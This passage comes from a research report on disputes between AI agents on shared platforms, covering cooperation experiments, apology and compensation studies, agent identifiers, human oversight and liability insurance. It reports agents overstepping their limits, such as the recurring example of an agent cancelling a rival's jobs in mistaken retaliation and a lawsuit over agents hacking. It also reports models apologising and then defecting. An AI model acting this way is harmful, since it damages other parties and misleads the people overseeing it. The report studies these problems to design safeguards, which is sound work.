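Contracts can also leave a trusting agent worse off. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets if everyone defects. The Qwen model averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets if everyone cooperates. Some agents were evidently collecting payments at others' expense. These averages varied a lot between runs, but a firm should still limit what its agent may sign away.

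The near-perfect scores after selection depend on the weaker models disappearing. But a firm may keep a cheap or outdated model for years, and everyone else on the service has to interact with it. The scores from the equal mix are a better guide to that situation.

### A test without accidents

None of the conditions in *CoopEval* included noise. The program never changed an agent's chosen move, and it always reported past moves correctly. Agents gave a probability for each move and the program drew one accordingly, so an agent could defect after giving cooperation the higher probability, but only if it had also given defection some probability.

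In the tests with a mediator or a contract, the agents also played each game only once, so they had no earlier harm to avenge and no later round in which to retaliate. The results are therefore good evidence that these mechanisms can prevent a first defection, but they don't show whether the mechanisms can stop a spiral that has already begun.

Researchers could fill this gap by having agents play many rounds under a contract while flipping some moves and falsifying some records. False records matter more for a contract than for the simple mediator, because a contract charges agents based on the record. Suppose the record shows 80 percent of defections but also shows a defection in 5 percent of the rounds in which an agent cooperated. Defecting then raises an agent's chance of having to pay by 75 percentage points, so the payment has to exceed 2/0.75, or about 2.7 points, to deter defection.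 If the record shows only 30 percent of defections, the payment has to exceed 8 points, and an agent that cooperated loses that much whenever the record wrongly shows a defection. If the record is equally likely to show a defection whether or not one occurred, no payment deters defection.

### Reputation and gossip

In the reputation systems, agents met new partners every round and saw a record of how each partner had behaved. The simpler system averaged 0.32 across games, ranging from 0.04 in the traveler's dilemma to 0.67 in the trust game. Agents defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. They didn't reward good behaviour, and cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history.

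This pattern is worrying because an agent that makes one mistake may then face defections from agents it has never harmed, and if it retaliates, its record gets worse. Other agents can't tell from a record of only its own moves whether it attacked or was responding to an attack. The fuller record would in principle show the difference, but agents did slightly worse with it, perhaps because they handled the long histories badly.

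Gossip worked better in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Agents decided whether to give up some of their own payoff to help a partner they would never meet again, and the partner then told everyone what had happened, in one of five tones. Without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 never helped and GPT-4o Mini helped 36 percent of the time. Gossip consistently increased cooperation across the eight models tested, and persistent defectors gradually lost their partners. The messages included the partner's judgement as well as the facts, which may have helped, but the games and models differ too much from those in *CoopEval* to be sure.

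In theory, gossip can sustain this kind of help if agents care enough about the future. If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 5, an agent has to value the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one. But this result relies on agents refusing to help anyone ever reported to have defected. If each honest agent were falsely reported once every hundred rounds on average, 63 percent of them would be outcasts after a hundred rounds. Zhu and colleagues found that their agents could withstand some false gossip by checking it against their own experience, which an agent can't do if it has never met the accused. In the theory, cooperation collapses if every report is untruthful.

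### What a third party needs to know

The mechanisms differ in how much information they need.

| Third party | What it needs to know |
|---|---|
| Delegation mediator | Which agents have delegated |
| Contract | What each agent did |
| Reputation system | What each agent did, and whether it was responding to an earlier harm |
| Arbitrator | What each agent did and why, whom it acted for, and how much damage it caused |

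The simple mediator needs the least information because it makes the moves itself and never judges anyone, but it can't help once the damage is done. In the opening dispute over the queue, an arbitrator would need to know that the disk was full, that the forty jobs were ordinary work, and that the retailer's agent cancelled them because it believed they were an attack. It would also need an estimate of what the lost stock count and late deliveries cost, and no single log contains all of this information.

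### Identifying agents and recording their actions

Chan and colleagues propose giving an identifier to each agent instance, meaning a copy of an agent running for one user. The identifier could also cover any helper agents the instance creates, so that splitting up a harmful task wouldn't hide who was behind it. A separate step, identity binding, links the agent to a person or company that can answer for it. A trusted intermediary could keep this link private and reveal it only when there was good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

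A service can already cut off an agent by revoking its access or blocking its internet address. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out that the agent can then move to another service, and that telling its user won't help if the user isn't paying attention. An identifier would let other services recognise the agent. The main objection is loss of privacy. A leak could expose users who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers, and attackers could use the identifiers to find valuable targets.

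Signed logs make it harder to frame someone. An agent signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check that the key's holder signed it and that nobody has changed it since. If the queue accepted only signed commands, a third party couldn't cancel a job in the shipping firm's name without stealing its key. Agents could also sign a short reason for each action when they take it. If the platform recorded when it received each entry, neither side could invent a better reason after the dispute began.

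But a signature can't show that an entry is true. An agent can sign a false statement or leave out an embarrassing action, and an honest agent can sign a mistake. The retailer's agent, for example, would have sincerely signed an entry that wrongly blamed the shipping firm for sabotage.

Agents could report suspected harms through an incident channel instead of retaliating. These reports would reveal damage that an agent's developer can't see, including damage by agents running on private computers. But agents can produce convincing false reports in large numbers, and no company or government is obliged to respond to the incidents that public AI databases already collect. An agent that reports a cancelled job and gets no response has little reason to report the next one.

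A platform could often do more good by undoing the damage, which Chan and colleagues call a rollback and compare to a bank reversing a fraudulent payment. If the platform could restore the forty jobs within a minute, the shipping firm's agent would have little reason to retaliate. But rollbacks can't undo a missed delivery, and firms may supervise their agents less carefully if someone else will repair the damage. Charging for each rollback would reduce that second problem.

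Most of this still lacks common standards. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the missing standards that other safeguards depend on. It distinguishes between agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. The shared queue is the second case, so its owner could require identifiers and signed commands without waiting for an international standard. No single owner can impose those requirements on the open internet.

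Communication between agents has moved faster. Google has worked with a number of large companies to develop A2A, a protocol for the messages agents exchange. Two agents can use it to discuss a dispute, but it doesn't determine which of them is right.

### When the third party is biased

A player may have reason to keep using a biased mediator. Suppose two players, A and B, delegate to a mediator that normally cooperates for both, but in a tenth of rounds defects for A while cooperating for B. A averages 3.2 points and B averages 2.7. B would get only 1 point by leaving, so it does better by staying as long as the mediator defects against it in fewer than two thirds of rounds. Ivanov and colleagues call mediators fair in the sense that nobody who delegates does worse than by acting alone, but this standard allows a very unequal split.

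A published rule lets agents spot a bias like this before they delegate, as long as the mediator follows it. But a platform has reasons to cheat. For example, it may not want to rule against the retailer if the retailer pays ten times as much for computing as the shipping firm does. Letting both sides approve the mediator and having an outsider audit its decisions would help, though the auditor can also fail.

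Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. It often did none of the checks it claimed to do, and a 2009 study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate. A badly run certification program for peaceful agents could attract aggressive ones in the same way, and other agents might take fewer precautions around them.

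A mediator can also be fair to its members while harming everyone else. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion. A contract that fines a firm for cutting its prices has the same form as one that fines it for cancelling jobs.

### Referring the dispute to people

An agent can also stop and ask its principal what to do, as some of Anthropic's agents did when they negotiated their own truce. Chan and colleagues describe an oversight layer with a monitor that detects when an agent needs help and a way for a person to approve or reject its actions. The layer works even if only one firm adopts it. Recording the person's approval also makes it easier to tell later who was responsible.

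The main objection is that people have too little time and attention. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and refers one in a thousand to a person sends ten requests. A firm with a hundred such agents gets a thousand requests a day, which would take about 33 hours to answer at two minutes each. People who face that many requests tend to approve them without reading. An automated reviewer could handle most of them, but if it runs on the same model as the agent, it may make the same mistake about who is to blame.

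The load is much lower if an agent needs approval only for actions that harm someone else's work, which should be rare. But the agent still has to wait for an answer, and the other side's agent may keep acting in the meantime.

Asking a person doesn't guarantee a peaceful answer either. A manager who reads "shipping firm sabotaged stock count" may get angry and choose a harsher response than the agent would have. The request should include the evidence against the agent's conclusion, and ideally a person at each firm should see both sides' records before either decides.

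### Making conflict less destructive

Even if threats and retaliation continue, principals can try to make them less harmful. One way is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to agents' instructions that leaves every side at least as well off as before, however the agents would have handled the original dispute. The sides don't have to agree on who is right or who would have won. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea in a 2022 paper.

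One version is the surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob has told his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if Bob's agent refuses and Alice carries it out, Bob's business is unharmed.

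It can be hard to make a language model respond to a threat to burn money as it would to an ordinary threat, because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues tested several methods on 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Two methods worked much better than simply instructing the model. In one, the researchers trained the model to respond to both threats alike. In the other, one prompt detected a threat to burn money, a second rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and a third asked for a response without revealing the change. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the one with three prompts had fewer side effects on the model's other behaviour.

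The main objection is that Alice has to believe Bob's agent really cares about burnt money, while Bob would be better off if it only pretended to. The scenarios tested how an agent responds to a threat, but not whether anyone would believe in its surrogate goal. Bob could let Alice inspect the agent's instructions, but she would also need to know that the agent was running on them and that Bob wouldn't change them later.

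Surrogate goals also work only when the threatener gains nothing from the harm itself. If the shipping firm's agent cancels the stock count purely in revenge, the two firms could agree to have their agents treat the cancellation of a labelled dummy job as an equal injury. But if it cancels the stock count to get the computing capacity, cancelling a dummy job would not work as a substitute.

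## Tests of apology and compensation among agents

Before a game starts, a contract can set what an agent will owe for harming another. Without a contract, an agent that has harmed another must decide afterwards whether to apologise and whether to offer anything with the apology.

### What an apology tells the victim

Suppose that 80 percent of the defections an agent suffers are accidents and the other 20 percent come from partners who mean to exploit it again. If apologising requires no sacrifice, both kinds of partner have reason to do it, so the chance that a defection was an accident is still 80 percent after an apology. If exploiters apologised half as often as the others, the chance would rise to 89 percent. If apologising required a greater sacrifice than any exploiter would make, it would rise to 100 percent.

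*When It's Good to Feel Bad* explains that apologies can end a run of retaliation if they are costly or impossible to fake. A signed log would make an agent's apology harder to fake. Among people, though, a costly apology does more to make the offender seem sincere than to win forgiveness, according to Ohtsubo and Higuchi in *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*.

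### How much to pay after one mistake

With the usual payoffs, an agent that defects by mistake gets 5 points and its victim gets 0. The table shows the effect of a payment from the defector to the victim.

| Payment | Offender ends with | Victim ends with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | Defecting and apologising is profitable |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | The offender gains nothing by defecting |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | The victim has lost nothing |

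A payment of 3 points therefore fully compensates the victim. If both agents then cooperate, the offender has 5 points after two rounds and the victim has 6. Under contrition each would have 5, so paying leaves the offender no worse off and gives the victim one more point.

A deliberate defector may also be willing to give up 3 points. If it refuses after defecting, both agents could defect from then on, and it would lose 2 points a round. It should therefore give up the 3 points if it expects more than one and a half further rounds on average. Giving up this many points is evidence that the offender wants the relationship to continue, but not that the harm was an accident.

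Planning to defect and then pay, however, usually leaves the defector worse off, with 2 points instead of 3. The plan makes sense only if the gain is unusually large or the defector often escapes payment. If the freed capacity were worth 7 points, the defector could pay 3 and keep 4. This does no harm if the 3 points cover the victim's whole loss, since the defector has in effect bought the capacity. If the payment leaves out the losses from late deliveries, the defector can profit from cancelling jobs while the victim ends up worse off. Even with the ordinary gain, a payment of 3 no longer deters defection if the defector has to pay less than two thirds of the time.

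### Agreements, revenge and the price of an apology

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) studied a simulated population of 100 players who could abuse apologies. Players met in pairs for ten rounds on average. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the partner 2. Noise sometimes flipped a move, and players tended to copy others who had scored better.

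Before the first round, a player could spend 0.25 points to propose that both cooperate throughout. If the partner accepted, the agreement lasted until someone defected, even by mistake. The defector then gave the other player 4 points, and each player followed a fixed rule, such as tit-for-tat or constant defection, for the remaining rounds.

When apologies were not possible, the most successful players proposed agreements, kept them, and took revenge by defecting in every round after a breach. They did better than players who walked away after a breach. Agreements backed by revenge also raised cooperation, to about 60 percent in the most cooperative version of the model. But accidental defections trigger revenge too. If noise flips one move in ten, only about 12 percent of agreements between two honest players would survive ten rounds.

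Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let a player who had defected save the agreement by giving the victim a set number of points. The result depended on whether this number was larger than 1, which is what a player gives up by cooperating. Suppose an apology is worth 0.5 points. A player who defects and apologises in every round gets 2 points from the partner's cooperation and gives back 0.5, which leaves 1.5 points instead of the 1 point earned by cooperating. The victim keeps forgiving and loses 0.5 points each round. In the simulations, players who repeatedly defected and apologised took over when apologies were small, and cooperation fell below the level that revenge alone had produced.

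Apologies worked best when the apologizer gave up between 1 and 4 points, more than a player gives up by cooperating but less than the penalty for ending the agreement. With one move in ten flipped, apologies kept working until they required about 7 points, when revenge became the better strategy again. When players could choose how many points to offer and demand, those who demanded a larger apology than they would offer always did badly.

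The threshold of 1 point is what a player saves by defecting, which would be 2 points with the usual payoffs. The victim loses more than this in both games (2 points in the model and 3 with the usual payoffs), so a payment can prevent abuse without fully compensating the victim.

Apology is easier in the model than it would be between firms, because both players always know who defected and the 4-point penalty is collected automatically. The prior agreement also seems to matter. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, a review of related models, reports that apologies are uncommon between players who have made no commitment to each other, especially if apologising is costly. The owner of a shared queue could write such a commitment into the queue's terms of service.

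### What language models did after apologising

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models act on their apologies. It collected 8,640 game records from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, with each model always paired with a copy of itself.

The researchers told the agents the outcome of a round they had not played: both had cooperated, both had defected, or one had exploited the other. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and picked a reason from a list. After seeing the other's message, each chose its next move, and the experiment ended. In most records, the researchers also told the agents the outcome of one earlier round and who had apologised after it.

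GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they defected and rarely otherwise. Claude was less consistent. The next table shows how often each side cooperated after an agent apologised for exploiting its partner.

| Model | Agent that apologised | Its victim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

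GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always acted on their apologies, but their victims often defected anyway. A victim playing contrite tit-for-tat would also defect once, so these defections don't necessarily mean a spiral had started. One more round would have shown whether the victims were punishing once or had stopped cooperating.

After exploiting its partner, Claude cooperated in 73 percent of cases if it had apologised and 41 percent if it had not, so its apologies helped predict cooperation. Mistral's apologies could be misleading. After mutual defection, it cooperated 49 percent of the time if it had apologised and 94 percent if it had not. It also apologised almost every time its partner had exploited it, although it had done nothing wrong, and then cooperated only about 20 percent of the time. In the 30 such cases without any earlier history, both agents apologised and both defected.

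Past apologies affected Claude most. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised about 70 percent of the time if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but only 23 percent if it alone had. Two agents with this habit could easily both stop apologising, each because the other didn't.

The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", but Claude also sometimes proposed that both players choose Option A in order to cooperate. It is impossible to tell from the records whether this was confusion or strategy. An agent that receives an apology should look for a specific commitment, such as "I will not cancel your jobs before noon", and check whether the other agent keeps it.

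### When the models could pay

In 480 of the records, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. No model took over any points after mutual cooperation or after its partner had exploited it. The table covers agents that had exploited their partner, and its last three columns include only the cases in which they took over points.

| Model | Paid | Average payment | Payer cooperated | Victim cooperated | Both cooperated |
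|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Mistral paid every time, and its victims almost never cooperated afterwards. It was also the only model to pay after mutual defection, and 70 percent of those cases ended in mutual defection again. Willingness to pay was therefore a poor predictor of what either side would do next.

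The compensation was also too small to cover the victims' losses. The victim had received 10 penalty points, compared with the 2 it would have received under mutual cooperation in two versions of the game and 5 in the third. Covering the difference would have taken an average of 7 points across the three versions, well above what GPT-5.5 and Mistral gave.

In this part of the study, exploited agents defected on the next move at very different rates depending on the model: 2 of 60 cases with GPT-5.5, 28 with Claude, 39 with Gemini and 59 with Mistral. If these rates hold elsewhere, which model receives an apology matters at least as much as how good the apology is.

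The results for Gemini and Claude don't show whether payment works, because each agent chose when to pay. Gemini's victims cooperated in all 8 cases with a payment but in only 4 of the 22 with an apology alone, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But Gemini may have paid mostly in the version of the game where victims were most willing to cooperate anyway, or written more convincing messages when it paid. Claude's results point the other way, with both agents cooperating in 21 percent of cases with a payment and 56 percent without. To find out what payment does, researchers would have to randomize which offers go through and how large they are.

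The study is also limited as evidence about mistakes because the researchers assigned the defections and didn't tell the agents whether those defections were accidental, so neither agent had a genuine accident to explain. Both agents also saw the same record, which rules out any dispute over who was to blame.

### Who pays when the agent owns nothing

The penalty points in these games belonged to the agents, but a real agent usually has no money, so the obvious party to pay compensation is its principal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the American rule that a principal is liable for wrongs its agent commits within the authority it was given, and suggests a comparable rule for firms that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The retailer gave its agent permission to cancel jobs in the shared queue, so it would have trouble arguing that it had nothing to do with the forty cancellations.

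The law on who is liable for an agent's actions is still unsettled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects courts to treat an agent as the instrument of the firm that deploys it, but the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", and that OpenAI calls the suit meritless. The developer may share the blame with the deployer. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes holding an agent's provider responsible when the agent goes beyond its instructions, and suggests that providers of high-risk agents carry insurance or post a bond before certification.

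A principal may be slow to pay or hard to find. A deposit avoids both problems because the money is already set aside. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends relying at first on the people and firms behind agents, then moving gradually towards insurance and deposits. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the deposit could be computing time, which an agent forfeits if it breaks a contract. This would suit a shared queue, but the paper leaves the details to future work.

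Insurance can cover losses larger than any reasonable deposit, but it makes compensation a weaker signal of the retailer's intentions. If an insurer pays the full 3 points after every defection, the retailer loses nothing when its agent cancels someone's jobs, so others can't infer its intentions from the payment. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns of this moral hazard when insurance isn't tied to responsibility. Insurers could require the retailer to pay the first part of every claim. With the usual payoffs, that part has to exceed the 2 points gained by defecting, and the insurer can pay the rest. Insurers could also charge more for agents with bad records. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) studies how to estimate expected losses from an agent's recorded behaviour.

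Firms can't assume their current insurance covers any of this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that in late 2025, brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen by then. By August 2026, insurers were reviewing who is liable when an agent causes a loss (Rooprai and Saini, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*). By November, AI exclusions were spreading through standard business policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

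The insurer Cowbell will sell a separate policy to American businesses from 1 January 2027. It covers incidents in which an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy may pay for claims including bodily injury and property damage, but the announcement doesn't mention a rival's late deliveries, so the retailer would need to check whether those are covered before relying on it.

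### Pricing the harm

The most detailed pricing scheme is Recourse, which Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*. Before an agent may take a risky action, its operator registers a way to undo the damage, a formula for pricing what can't be undone, a maximum payout, and a deposit. If the action causes damage, the system first tries to undo it, then charges only for the remaining loss. In one sample contract, for deleted database records, the payout depends on the number of lost rows and the length of the outage, and is capped at $1,000.

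The shared queue could use a similar formula, say $5 for each job the platform can't restore and $30 for each hour of delay. If the retailer's agent cancelled forty jobs and the platform restored thirty of them after three hours, the retailer would owe $50 plus $90, or $140. Like the old lists of prices for injuries, the formula leaves little to argue about. It works only for losses that somebody can measure and cap in advance, so Recourse excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation.

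In simulations with synthetic data, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with a system that only checked permissions and reversed actions where it could. An ordinary escrow account run by a central platform did exactly as well, so Recourse's blockchain is useful mainly to firms that don't trust the platform to hold the money.

Deposits also have to be large enough to cover agents that fail together, since fifty agents built on the same model could easily make the same mistake at the same time. With a deposit of ten times the maximum payout, Recourse could pay every claim when eight arrived at once, but not when sixteen did.

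### False claims and false accusations

If agents can be compensated for harm, some will claim for harm they never suffered. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that requires claimants to post a bond. An agent's provider promises that the agent will obey certain rules, such as never deleting anything without permission, and deposits money behind each promise. Software records the agent's actions, and an independent verifier checks the record when someone makes a claim. If the agent broke the rule, the claimant gets the payout and its bond back; otherwise, the provider keeps the bond. A provider that fails to produce a matching record within three days loses automatically, so it can't win by deleting the evidence.

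In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected violations in 64 percent of the runs that contained any, and in 80 percent once agents kept better records. It wrongly reported violations in about 7 percent of the clean runs. At that rate, a bond of about a quarter of a point would make random false claims for a 3-point payout unprofitable. But a clever claimant wouldn't choose at random, because the same record always produces the same verdict, and anyone who discovers what causes a false alarm can cause it again.

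The design would need changes before rivals could use it. Only a registered party to an agent's session can claim, which would normally exclude the shipping firm. Each promise pays out at most once per session, so cancelling forty jobs could cost no more than cancelling one. A claimant also gets paid even if it tricked the agent into breaking the rule. This is a reasonable way to make providers build robust agents, but it would give the shipping firm a reason to provoke the retailer's agent into cancelling jobs.

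Recourse relies on outsiders to challenge inflated claims, and rewards them from the claimant's bond when they are right. When challengers did so in the simulations, inflated claims failed. With no active challengers, losses rose about fivefold. When challengers colluded, the system wrongly rejected 58 percent of claims.

If refusing a demand for payment would start a conflict that loses an innocent agent 2 points a round, the agent would lose less by paying 3 points than by fighting for two rounds. But paying puts a false admission on the record and invites more demands. A better response is to put the disputed amount in escrow, state that this is not an admission, send the relevant logs and keep cooperating until an arbitrator decides. The accuser then knows that the claim will be paid if it is sound, and the accused gets the amount back if it isn't. Without the explicit denial, a contrite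 accuser could take continued cooperation for a confession. None of these studies has tested this response.

### What has been tried

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes another arrangement, the Agentic Risk Standard, in which a third party holds the agent's fee until the job is done. If the agent handles the customer's money, an underwriter can also promise to cover losses in return for a premium, and may require a deposit from the agent's provider. The next table shows how far each scheme has progressed.

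| Scheme | Who pays | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable agent insurance | The agent's provider, from a deposit | 16 test claims on a live blockchain |
| Recourse | The agent's operator, from a deposit | A test network, with simulated losses |
| Agentic Risk Standard | The provider's deposit and an underwriter | Simulation |
| Forfeited computing time | The agent, from a deposit | Proposal only |
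| Cowbell's policy | An insurer | On sale from January 2027 |

The 16 claims on the live blockchain were the researchers' own tests of their software, not disputes between strangers. They show that the payments work mechanically, but nobody has yet tested whether a payment from one of these schemes stops the victim's agent from retaliating.
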